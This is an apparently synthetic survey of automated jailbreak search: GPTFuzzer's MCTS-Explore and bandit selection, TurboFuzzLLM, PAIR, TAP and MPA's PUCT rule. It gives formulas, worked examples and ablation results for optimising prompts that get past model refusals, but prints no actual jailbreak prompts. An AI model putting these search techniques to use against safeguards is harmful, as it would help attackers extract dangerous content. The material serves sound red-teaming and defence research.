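# Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary algorithms for optimising single-turn jailbreak prompts

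## Jailbreak templates, and prompt writing as a search problem

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the first ones by hand and shared them on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Programs now do much of the writing. They try a prompt on a model, score the answer and use the score to choose what to try next. These programs often use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which comes from game-playing programs, or evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate prompts and create new ones from the best.

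*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines an attack as follows. The attacker starts with a request P that the model under attack, called the target model, would refuse, and submits an altered prompt P′ to try to get an answer to P. An answer that strays from P does not count as a success, even if the target has not refused.

Altering the prompt can help because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. Some prompts create a conflict between following instructions and refusing, and the model follows the instructions. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives. Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a vast and varied body of text, but its safety training uses a much smaller one, so it understands some inputs well that it never learned to refuse.

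Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were among the strongest models of early 2023. That figure is now dated. *JailMeter* (2026), which re-tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, found that success falls on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. But *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the same two failure modes to explain jailbreaks, and reports evidence that techniques that fail individually can succeed in combination.

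### How templates spread and wear out

A template is a prewritten text with a gap where any harmful request can be inserted. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines the jailbreak prompt as the template and the inserted question together. A static attack uses the template unchanged, whatever the target answers. It takes almost no effort to run, and anyone can copy it.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Most appeared on Reddit and Discord until August 2023, after which most appeared on websites that collect prompts. Most of the 803 accounts that shared them posted only once, but 28 kept posting for more than 100 days. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used the votes on one such website to estimate which template a user would have picked on a given day in 2023, and found that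 different templates dominated at different times.

Developers could see these texts too. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) followed successive versions of one template family, found that the older versions succeeded less often, and put this down to OpenAI recognising the pattern and blocking it. Shen and colleagues were able to measure the decline on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. Their figures are attack success rates (ASR), here the share of forbidden questions that drew an answer:

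| GPT-3.5 version | Question alone | With a template, on average | With the best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The rate for plain questions is high because the set includes topics, such as political lobbying and legal advice, that the model mostly answered without a template. By November, the model was much less likely to answer a question inside a template than the same question alone. The new version refused even a simple sum when it came inside one of the templates that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. The template seems to have triggered the refusals more than the request did.

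This kind of recognition is brittle. When Shen and colleagues randomly changed a tenth of the words, the best template's success rate rose from 47.7% back up to 85.7%, and they typically needed fewer than ten tries to beat the original rate. Yu and colleagues found that a template that had failed on an updated GPT-3.5 worked again once they added some text. Blocking a known template can therefore leave close variants working, and a program can search for those variants faster than a person can.

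In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated a set of attacks every two weeks. After OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in February 2024, the hand-written templates lost most of their effectiveness, while three methods that search for prompts, including GPTFUZZER, stayed fairly steady. This is to be expected, since a search can start again on the new version. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found the same order at far lower success rates. Static templates came last and tree search first against all three models tested, and tree search succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts.

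### The search problem

A search-based attack tries prompts on a model, scores the results and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Write x for the harmful request, M(p) for the target's answer to a prompt p, and J for the judge, which is the person, classifier or language model that scores the answer, say from 0 to 1. The attacker wants

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J(x, M(p)),$$

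that is, the prompt among all possible prompts whose answer the judge scores highest.

Nobody can find that maximum by trying every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that models read), there are about 10^94 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and the template-based prompts that Chu and colleagues measured averaged 677 tokens. A practical search therefore returns the best prompt it has found. The algorithm in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) stops as soon as a score passes a set threshold, and otherwise returns the highest-scoring prompt it tried.

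In many optimisation problems a gradient shows the way: it tells the program how the score would move if the input changed slightly. Text has no slight changes of that kind, since one token either replaces another or does not, and computing gradients requires the model's weights. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, add that a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour a lot and unpredictably. They consider current gradient methods for prompts unreliable. One of the best known, GCG, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a string of 20 tokens. (A query is one call to the target model; calls to a model that writes prompts or to a judge count separately.)

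A search can make some progress using scores alone. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) took three optimisers normally used to make prompts more useful and had them maximise a danger score from 0 to 1. They searched over the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, rather than over a single user message, but the mathematics is nearly the same. The mean score rose from 0.09 to 0.79 for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and from 0.05 to 0.35 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Because the same judge guided the search and measured the outcome, part of the gain could come from prompts that suit that judge, although a manual check of 25 answers agreed with its scores.

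### What counts as a success

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, warn against measuring an attack with the score it optimised, and built a common test partly for that reason. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them textual, and a fixed procedure. The tester runs the target on N test cases, a classifier marks each answer 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if not, and the ASR is the average:

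$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y),$$

where f(x_i) is the target's answer to test case i, y is the behaviour and c is the classifier. The procedure also fixes the length of the answers, because Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under older, keyword-based scoring. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) values HarmBench particularly for developing attacks and defences side by side under controlled conditions.

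Two other collections turn up often. AdvBench is an older list of 520 requests that a language model wrote, and it repeats itself: 24 of them ask for the same kind of instructions. That count comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, who offered 313 more carefully chosen requests in six categories. Their StrongREJECT score also grades how useful an answer is:

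$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0, while an answer rated 0.75 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing scores their average, 0.625. Souly and colleagues wanted a graded score because many jailbreaks of the time got the model to comply but produced nonsense, since getting past the safety training tended to make the model less capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that this loss of capability shrinks as models get stronger, almost to nothing for Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting.

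An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts requests or attempts. If a search tries ten prompts for each of 100 requests, and gets exactly one success on 50 of the requests and none on the rest, its ASR is 50% by request and 5% by attempt. The ASR also depends on how responses are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one type of attack at 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a language model applying StrongREJECT's instructions.

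### The loop, and two ways to run it

Nearly all search-based attacks share a loop. The program chooses one of its existing candidate prompts, changes it, sends the new version to the target, has a judge score the answer, and updates its records. It repeats these steps until a score is high enough or the budget runs out. The first candidates, called seeds, are often templates that people wrote. Yu and colleagues borrowed their version of the loop from fuzzing, a software testing method dating from 1990 in which a tester feeds a program altered inputs until one makes it crash.

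The methods differ most in how they choose which prompt to change and what information they keep. Always changing the best prompt so far can trap a search among minor variants of one idea, while choosing at random wastes queries.

MCTS handles this by growing a tree. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tree search, describes a form that can fit prompt writing well, in which each node holds a complete candidate and each branch leads to a rewrite of it. Say the root is a seed prompt with three rewrites below it, A, B and C. The search has tried branch A ten times, with an average score of 0.40, branch B ten times, with an average of 0.10, and branch C once, with a score of 0.20. One cycle of the search has four steps.

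1. Selection: the program walks down from the root, weighing each branch's average against how little it has tried that branch. (A formula called UCT usually does the weighing.) A has the best average, but one trial reveals little about C, so the program picks C.
2. Expansion: it rewrites C to make a new prompt, D, and hangs D below C.
3. Evaluation: it sends D to the target, and the judge scores the answer 0.80. A game-playing program would have to play on to the end of the game here to see who wins. A prompt is already complete, so one query will do.
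4. Backpropagation: the score travels back up the path. C's branch now has two trials and an average of 0.50, and the average over the whole tree rises from 0.25 to 0.27.

In the next cycle, C's branch looks better than A's, so the program is more likely to return to it. Wei and colleagues note that tree search works best when the final result can be checked reliably, as code can with a test suite. A jailbreak search relies only on its judge, and if the judge's errors are consistently biased, the search will favour the branches it overrates.

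A genetic algorithm, the most familiar kind of evolutionary algorithm, keeps a population instead of a tree. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the general cycle in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*. Selection picks parents, favouring those with higher fitness scores. Crossover joins part of one parent to part of another, and mutation then changes part of the result, such as a word or a sentence. In the search attack that Nasr and colleagues built, a language model suggests the mutations. For example, a population might start with four prompts that score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Testing four children takes four queries, and they might score 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The program keeps the best four of the eight prompts, which raises the population's average fitness from 0.30 to 0.50.

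This requires only answers to score from the target, so Dong and colleagues think it suits models that attackers can only query. A basic genetic algorithm keeps no record of the prompts it discards, whereas a tree search keeps a count for every branch, including the poor ones. However, a genetic algorithm can use crossover to combine two partly successful prompts, which a plain tree search cannot do because each node has only one parent.

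### One message, and what the attacker can see

In a single-turn attack, the final prompt is one message with no earlier conversation, however many candidates the search tried. A multi-turn attack leads the target towards the request over several exchanges. Yu and colleagues rewrote the multi-turn templates in their collection as single messages, so that each candidate would use exactly one query and all would compete on equal terms. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which evolves simulated conversations, calls single-prompt optimisation the dominant approach in automated jailbreaking.

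Attackers also differ in their access to the target. With white-box access, they have the weights and can compute gradients. With black-box access, they see only outputs. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the service returns token probabilities along with the text or only the text. Most searches in this field need only text, but there are exceptions even among genetic algorithms. Chu and colleagues class AutoDAN, one of the best known, as white-box.

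### Who runs these searches

Much of the published work comes from people who want to find failures before someone else does. Mazeika and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies still relied on manual red teaming, in which people attack a model before its release, and that this approach could not cover the range of situations a model would meet. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on detectors for misuse of Google's models, reports that jailbreak discovery has increasingly moved to automated search.

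Developers also use search because testing a defence only against old attacks can make it look stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

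Nasr and colleagues concede that attackers could use the same tools, but argue that withholding them would be more dangerous because developers would keep trusting defences that do not work. Wei and colleagues showed more restraint in publishing *Jailbroken*. They informed OpenAI and Anthropic of their preliminary results and left the exact prompts for their strongest attacks out of the paper.

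## GPTFuzzer: tree search over a pool of rewritten templates

GPTFuzzer (Yu et al., 2023) searches for templates rather than complete prompts, so an attacker can reuse the result with other questions. It starts with templates that people wrote, has a language model rewrite them, and keeps the rewrites that work. It chooses which template to rewrite next using MCTS-Explore, an early use of tree search on jailbreaks that later systems have copied, pruned or replaced.

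### Origins in software fuzzing

GPTFuzzer is modelled on AFL, Michał Zalewski's widely used fuzzer. AFL keeps a pool of test inputs, picks one, changes some of its bits and runs the program under test on the result. If the changed input reaches code that earlier inputs did not, AFL adds it to the pool as a starting point for further changes, even if the program didn't crash.

Yu and colleagues had to replace two parts of AFL's method. Flipping bits in a sentence produces gibberish, so they used ChatGPT to rewrite the templates. An outsider also cannot see which parts of a language model an input has reached, so they used a judge that scores each answer 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. With only this score to go on, GPTFuzzer discards a rewrite that nearly worked, whereas AFL can build on an input that got further without causing a crash.

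The tree search also came from software testing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Alphuzz*, observed that most fuzzers scored each input separately and ignored which earlier input it came from. They arranged the inputs in a tree, with each one below its parent, and used MCTS to choose which to change next. Over ten runs on 188 programs with planted bugs, Alphuzz found 87 bugs and AFL found 83.

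### One iteration

Each turn of GPTFuzzer's loop has five steps.

1. MCTS-Explore chooses a template from the pool.
2. The program picks one of five rewriting operators, and ChatGPT applies it. One operator writes a new template in a similar style, one combines two templates (crossover), and the others lengthen, shorten or rephrase.
3. The program inserts the harmful question into the new template and sends the prompt to the target.
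4. The judge, a small language model that Yu and colleagues trained on answers they had labelled by hand, scores the answer.
5. If the attack succeeded, the new template joins the tree below its parent. If it failed, the program discards it. In both cases the program updates the records of the templates it passed on its way down the tree.

An attacker who wants an answer to one question uses one query per search iteration. To find a template that works on many questions, Yu and colleagues tested each new template on 100 questions and used the share of successes as its reward. Each iteration then takes 100 queries, so a budget of 50,000 queries allows only 500 new templates.

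Crossover is hard to represent in a tree because the new template has two parents, and a tree node can have only one. Zhao and colleagues faced the same problem with an AFL operation that splices two inputs. They recorded only the parent the search had selected, since AFL picked the other at random.

### The selection score

At each level of the tree, the program moves to the child with the highest score:

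$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here r̄ is the child's average reward so far, n is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term is high for templates that have done well, and the second is high for templates the search has rarely tried. Adding 1 to n avoids dividing by zero when a template is new.

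A template's reward comes from its rewrites, so r̄ measures how good the template is as a parent. A template that works well itself but produces poor rewrites will fall in the ranking.

Suppose that three starting templates, A, B and C, sit below the root, and c is 0.5. The search has visited A four times, with an average reward of 0.5, and B once, with a reward of 0.2. It has also visited C once, without success, which brings N to 6. A scores 0.5 + 0.5 × √(2 ln 6 / 5), or 0.92, and B scores 0.2 + 0.5 × √(2 ln 6 / 2), or 0.87. The search therefore picks A. If the new rewrite of A fails, the scores change as follows:

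| Template | Average reward before | Score at N = 6 | Average reward after | Score at N = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 (4 visits) | 0.92 | 0.40 (5 visits) | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 (1 visit) | 0.87 | 0.20 (1 visit) | 0.90 |
| C | 0.00 (1 visit) | 0.67 | 0.00 (1 visit) | 0.70 |

The search selects B next, although A's average reward is still twice B's. B's score rose without a new trial because N grew while B's count stayed at 1.

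This formula comes from work on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose which of several slot machines to play while still learning how well each one pays. The method is usually called UCB, for upper confidence bound, or UCT when a program applies it level by level down a tree. GPTFuzzer can also run UCB on the whole pool without a tree, in which case N is the total number of turns so far.

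PandaGuard, a software package that includes a version of GPTFuzzer, sets c to 0.5 for the tree and 1.0 for the flat pool in its source code. It also adds 0.01 instead of 1 to n in the second term of the tree's score, so a new template scores so high that the search will try it almost immediately.

### The two changes in MCTS-Explore

An ordinary tree search walks down until it reaches a leaf, a node with nothing below it. In a pool of templates, this excludes good candidates, because the search can never again rewrite a template that already has a successful rewrite below it.

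Yu and colleagues therefore let the walk stop early. After each step down, the program stops with probability p and rewrites the template it has reached. They set p to 0.1 in 2024, so a walk towards a leaf five levels down stops before reaching it about a third of the time. Zhao and colleagues had earlier solved the same problem by placing a copy of each parent among its own children. Their search chooses between the copy and the children by score, whereas GPTFuzzer stops at random, regardless of the template's score.

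The second change penalises long lineages. A search that keeps rewriting the descendants of one early success can end up with hundreds of relatives and little variety. When a rewrite succeeds with reward R, the program records

$$R' = \max(R - \alpha L,\ \beta)$$

for every node on the path, where L is the length of the path, α is the penalty per node and β is a minimum reward. The values in 2024 were 0.1 for α and 0.2 for β. In an attack on a single question, where a success earns 1, the recorded reward is 0.8 for a path of two nodes (the root and a starting template) and 0.5 for a path of five. From eight nodes on, it stays at 0.2.

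With 100 questions at a time, the same rule gives a rewrite on a two-node path a reward of 0.2 whether it succeeds on one question or 40. PandaGuard's version keeps these rewards different by multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks with depth. The flaw may matter little, since the search performed about equally well in 2024 when its developers varied α from 0.1 to 0.5 and β from 0 to 0.5.

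### Tree search or bandit?

GPTFuzzer can test each rewrite directly on the target, so it has no rollouts, the random playouts that game-playing programs traditionally use to judge a position. Zhao and colleagues count this kind of direct test as the simulation step of MCTS, and by that definition GPTFuzzer has all four steps.

The larger difference is in what a path through the tree represents. In a game, a path is a sequence of moves, and its value is known only when the game ends, so a player may have to make a dull move now to reach a winning position later. In GPTFuzzer, every node is a finished template that receives its reward immediately. The path records the template's ancestry, which the program uses to share evidence among relatives. When a grandchild succeeds, the averages of its parent and grandparent rise, so the search is more likely to return to that family. A flat bandit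 estimates each template's value separately, without using its relatives' results.

GPTFuzzer is therefore best described as a bandit method that runs on a family tree of templates. Later fuzzers for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material a model will process, differ in how much of this design they keep. *PROMPTFUZZ* (2024) keeps both the walk down the tree and the early stop. *AgentVigil* (2025) also keeps a tree of mutations, but testing each candidate takes substantial resources, so it uses a plain UCB score to avoid having to grow a deep tree.

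### What human templates could already do

To measure what the search added, Yu and colleagues first tried 77 unmodified human-written templates on 100 harmful questions. The targets were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two small open models, and the June 2023 version of ChatGPT.

| Target | Best single template | Best five together | Questions that at least one template got answered | Templates that never worked |
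|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99% | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 99% | 100% | 100 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% | 47% | 54 | 47 |

The percentages are shares of questions. "Best five together" counts a question as answered if any of the five templates worked on it.

A template publicly available online was already nearly perfect against ChatGPT, so a search had almost no room to improve on it. However, the average number of templates that worked per question fell from 51.55 on the March version to 22.38 on the June version. Of the three models, only Llama-2, which Meta had trained more heavily for safety, left room for a search to show a large gain.

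### What the search added

Yu and colleagues ran two tests on Llama-2-7B. The first allowed up to 500 queries for each of the 46 questions that the model had not answered with any human-written template. The second used 50,000 queries to search for templates that worked across all 100 questions. They repeated both tests with different sets of starting templates.

| Starting templates | Resistant questions answered | Average queries per question | Best single template after 50,000 queries | Best five together |
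|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 177.54 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 105.62 | 47% | 90% |
| The best five | 46 of 46 | 22.47 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 358.91 | 53% | 93% |

Starting with good templates cut the number of queries in the first test by a factor of about eight. But finding the best five templates had taken 7,700 queries, one for each pairing of a template and a question. Spread over the 46 resistant questions, that adds about 167 queries each, bringing the total to roughly 190 per question. An attacker interested only in those questions would have used slightly fewer queries by starting with all 77 templates. The ranking saves queries overall when the attacker can reuse it for many more questions.

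Starting from the three templates that had failed on every question against ChatGPT, the search produced one that worked on all 100 questions. This is consistent with the work of other researchers, who found in the same year that defences against known templates were brittle.

The 60% for the best template on Llama-2 somewhat overstates its performance, because Yu and colleagues picked it from hundreds of candidates and scored it on the questions that had guided the search. In a stricter test, they searched against all three models at once, then tried the five best templates on 100 new questions. For every question, at least one of the five worked on ChatGPT. At least one worked on GPT-4 for more than 60% of the questions, although the search had never queried that model. Human-written templates came second against the commercial models, ahead of the gradient method GCG.

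Yu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The rewrites tend to share the structure of the human-written templates they came from, so the search rarely finds a new kind of attack. The search also leaves the harmful question unchanged, so a keyword filter could catch it. Finally, the search sends so many queries that a service may block the account.

### How much the tree contributed

The evidence for MCTS-Explore comes from an ablation, an experiment that replaces one part of a system and keeps the rest the same. Yu and colleagues repeated the 50,000-query test on Llama-2 with other ways of choosing the next template. The simplest were random selection and round-robin, which takes the templates in turn.

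These were single runs. The peer-reviewed version, *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), repeated each experiment five times. It also used a harder set of 100 questions, on which all 77 human templates had failed, and added ordinary MCTS, without the two changes, as a comparison.

| Selection method | Best template, 2023 | Best five together, 2023 | Best template, 2024 | Best five together, 2024 |
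|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 29% | 59% | 29.15% | 56.59% |
| Random | 37% | 55% | 34.32% | 55.52% |
| Ordinary MCTS | not tested | not tested | 50.18% | 78.38% |
| UCB on a flat pool | 55% | 81% | 53.84% | 81.73% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% | 57.82% | 85.02% |

Most of the gain comes from the bandit formula, UCB. In 2023, switching from random choice to UCB raised the best template's success rate by 18 points, and the tree added another 5. In 2024, the gains were about 20 points and 4. This makes sense with a budget of only 500 turns. Round-robin spreads those turns over at least 77 templates, so each gets about six rewrites at most, however poor it is, while UCB can stop choosing poor templates early.

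The tree's own contribution is harder to establish. In the 2023 results, a 5-point difference was only five questions out of 100. Those results also varied by 13 points depending on the starting templates. The best template descended from ones that had never worked scored 53%, while the best descended from ones that had worked scored 47%. Either the choice of starting templates has surprising effects or single runs vary by several points.

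Repeating the runs removes only some of the uncertainty about whether the tree helps. MCTS-Explore's best template averaged 57.82% on Llama-2, with a standard deviation of 2.99 points, but the ablation gives no deviations for the other methods. If UCB's runs varied as much, a 4-point gap between two five-run averages would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two methods may also have differed in more than the tree. If the original experiments used the same values of c as PandaGuard, the flat version, UCB, weighted exploration twice as heavily as MCTS-Explore.

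Ordinary MCTS did worse than the flat pool, so using a tree did not help by itself. This is probably because ordinary MCTS can rewrite only leaves, while UCB can return to any template. The early stop lets MCTS-Explore rewrite templates that are not leaves. Yu and colleagues emphasise variety instead. Their diagrams show that UCB and ordinary MCTS concentrated on a few families of templates, while MCTS-Explore selected more evenly across families. That could explain why MCTS-Explore outperformed both, though they did not test the early stop and the penalty separately against ordinary MCTS.

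*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapted MCTS-Explore to chat templates, the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation, and found that rapid tree growth led to redundant exploration. Its version adds a node only if the node's template has an above-average success rate and reduces the model's accuracy on ordinary questions only slightly. It also periodically removes branches that have stopped improving.

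### TurboFuzzLLM

Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TurboFuzzLLM*, reworked GPTFuzzer at Amazon Web Services after finding it too inefficient in practice. It tried every new template on every question, even when the template was clearly useless, and it kept succeeding on the same easy questions. They made three main kinds of change.

TurboFuzzLLM adds five rewriting operators, two of which insert fixed text and three of which use a language model. It also replaces the tree search with a simpler bandit method, which picks templates at random some of the time and otherwise favours those with good records. Q-learning, a related learning method, chooses the operator and keeps a separate record for each original template's descendants. To save queries, TurboFuzzLLM abandons a new template after a run of failures on a tenth of the questions, and it tries the original templates before rewriting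 any.

Goel and colleagues compared the systems on 200 HarmBench behaviours, with a budget of 4,000 queries to the target. To make the comparison fair, they gave GPTFuzzer the same rewriting model and judge, and both systems stopped working on a question once they had an answer to it. Against GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, GPTFuzzer got answers to 28% of the questions and TurboFuzzLLM to 98%. They then removed the changes one at a time:

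| Version | Questions answered by GPT-4o | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| TurboFuzzLLM | 98% | 20.31 |
| With MCTS choosing the templates | 72% | 27.59 |
| Without the new operators | 54% | 37.06 |
| Without abandoning poor templates early | 31% | 65.59 |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% | 73.32 |
| GPTFuzzer with 20,000 queries | 69% | 143.95 |

The early exit mattered most. Testing a template on all 200 questions uses a twentieth of the budget, so GPTFuzzer could try little more than 20 new templates. Abandoning a poor template after 20 failures takes a tenth as many queries. Without the early exit, the new operators and selection rules together added only 3 points (31% against 28%), because the search ended before it could use them.

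Replacing the bandit with MCTS lowered the success rate by 26 points, which seems to contradict the earlier result in favour of the tree. The two experiments used different targets, budgets and bandit methods, so they do not settle which approach is better in general. Goel and colleagues also report single figures without error bars. Oddly, removing both new selection rules left the success rate at 76%, slightly higher than removing either one alone (72% and 75%). MCTS-Explore still has a clear advantage over random choice and round-robin, though not over other bandit methods.

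The templates that the search finds can be reused as a static attack. Goel and colleagues tried the templates TurboFuzzLLM had found for GPT-4o, unchanged, on 100 questions from another collection, JailbreakBench. At least one template worked on 97% of the questions, and the best single template worked on 69%.

Developers can use the same material for training. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B, a small Google model, on 1,171 successful prompts paired with safe answers. A new search against the fine-tuned model succeeded on 26% of the HarmBench questions, down from 100%, and needed about 76 queries per success instead of 7. But the training prompts included those questions, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

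## MPA: Monte Carlo tree search over rewriting steps

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Prompt Autogeneration for Jailbreak Attacks against LLMs* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MPA, short for MCTS-based Prompt Auto-generation, which rewrites the harmful request itself. GPTFuzzer, by contrast, keeps the request fixed and uses tree search to choose which template around it to rewrite. MPA grows a new tree for each request, and the search chooses what kind of rewrite to apply at each step. The result is a prompt for that one request, not a reusable template.

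Two earlier methods, PAIR and TAP, also have a language model rewrite a request over several rounds, but without MCTS. They are the main comparison for judging what MPA adds.

### PAIR: refinement in a loop

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses one language model to attack another. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the attacker model receives the harmful request and writes a prompt. The program sends the prompt to the target, and a judge scores the answer. If the attack failed, the program adds the prompt, answer and score to the attacker model's conversation, and the attacker model writes an assessment of what to improve, followed by a new prompt. The target receives each prompt as a fresh message without this history, so the attack stays single-turn.

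Long loops bring little benefit. Chao and colleagues found that a loop was most likely to succeed on its first or second query, and that the attacker model tended to get stuck beyond 50 rounds. They therefore ran 30 separate loops of at most three rounds each, or at most 90 queries per request. On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, PAIR's success rate was 88% against Vicuna-13B, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2-7B and 0% against Claude 2.1.

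Those targets are long out of date, and PAIR's success rate depends heavily on the judge. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran a small version of PAIR, with at most nine responses per request, on three open models. It succeeded on 88% to 96% of requests when judged by keyword matching, but on only 8% to 34% when a language model applied StrongREJECT's criteria.

### TAP: a tree without statistics

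TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends PAIR's loop into a tree. In *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes four variations of every prompt that survived the previous round.
2. An evaluator model deletes the variations that have drifted away from the original request. This uses no queries to the target.
3. The program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
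4. The program keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores and deletes the rest.

The search runs for up to ten rounds. With one variation per prompt and no deletions, it would be the same as a single PAIR loop.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the additions separately on GPT-4 Turbo, using 50 AdvBench requests that Chao and colleagues had selected to reduce repetition. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests, with 22.5 queries on average. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even though they ran the search 40 times for each request and counted the request as a success if any run succeeded. Without the check for drift, it succeeded on 72% and needed 55.4 queries. They explain that without the check, off-topic prompts could fill all ten places and push out the useful ones.

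TAP ranks prompts only by their latest scores. It keeps no averages or visit counts and cannot return to a deleted branch. In step 4, it therefore deletes a prompt that scores badly even if that prompt would have led to a good rewrite. A 2026 red-team study still ran TAP against Claude models.

### MPA's tree and the PUCT rule

Each node in MPA's tree holds a prompt, starting with the unmodified request at the root. Each branch applies one of ten types of rewrite to the prompt above it, so a prompt three levels down has been rewritten three times. Broadly, the rewrites give the target a role, change the form of the request, or reword and expand it. An attacker model, Vicuna-13B, writes each new prompt from the previous one and the chosen type of rewrite.

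At a node with prompt s, the program chooses the type of rewrite a with the highest value of

$$\beta(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c_p\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

This rule is a form of PUCT, which DeepMind used in its Go program AlphaGo Zero. Q(s,a) is the average score, on the judge's scale of 1 to 10, of the prompts found so far through that branch. N(s,a) is how many times the search has taken that branch, and the sum counts visits to all branches at that node. The constant c_p controls how much the search explores, and Wu and colleagues set it to 1.

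As in GPTFuzzer's formula, the second term is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried. PUCT's bonus shrinks faster as visits accumulate, because it divides by 1 + N rather than by the square root of 1 + N. It also depends on the prior P(s,a), so a branch with a prior near 0 gets almost no bonus, however rarely the search has tried it.

MPA builds the prior from the target's tendency to refuse. Models often begin their refusals with the same few words, and some services report how probable each possible first token of an answer was. MPA reads off the probability C that the answer opens like a refusal, and sets

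$$P(s,a) = 1 - C.$$

If the target had a 90% chance of opening with a refusal, the prior is 0.1.

This gives the search information that the judge's score lacks. A judge gives the lowest score to every plain refusal, whether the model was 99% or 55% likely to refuse. The prior differs between these cases, so it shows which failed prompt came closer. But it covers only the opening of the response, and a model can begin helpfully and still decline. Li and Song (2025) use a similar signal in *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* and warn that it may not reflect the eventual answer.

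"Prior" is a loose name for this quantity. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network estimates how promising a move is before the program tries it. MPA gets the refusal probability only by sending the rewritten prompt to the target, so it gets the prior and the first score at the same time. Wu and colleagues do not say what value the prior has before then. MACE, which Li and Song built mainly to train a defender, calculates its priors in advance by drafting a prompt for every type of rewrite and checking how likely the target is to refuse each one. This takes additional model calls.

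### From the judge back to the root

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only three types of rewrite, and the search has made four attempts. The scores at the root are:

| Type of rewrite | Visits | Average score | Prior | PUCT value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 2.03 |
| B | 1 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| C | 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The program follows branch A to the prompt at its end and picks a type of rewrite it has not yet tried on that prompt. The attacker model writes the new prompt, the target refuses, and the judge scores the answer 1. The target had an 80% chance of opening with a refusal.

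The program first updates the new prompt's parent. The branch between them now has one visit, an average of 1.0 and a prior of 0.2. The program then passes the score up to the root, where A's visits rise to 3 and its average falls to (2 × 2.0 + 1) / 3, or 1.67. A's prior at the root stays at 0.05 because the program passes the new refusal probability only to the direct parent.

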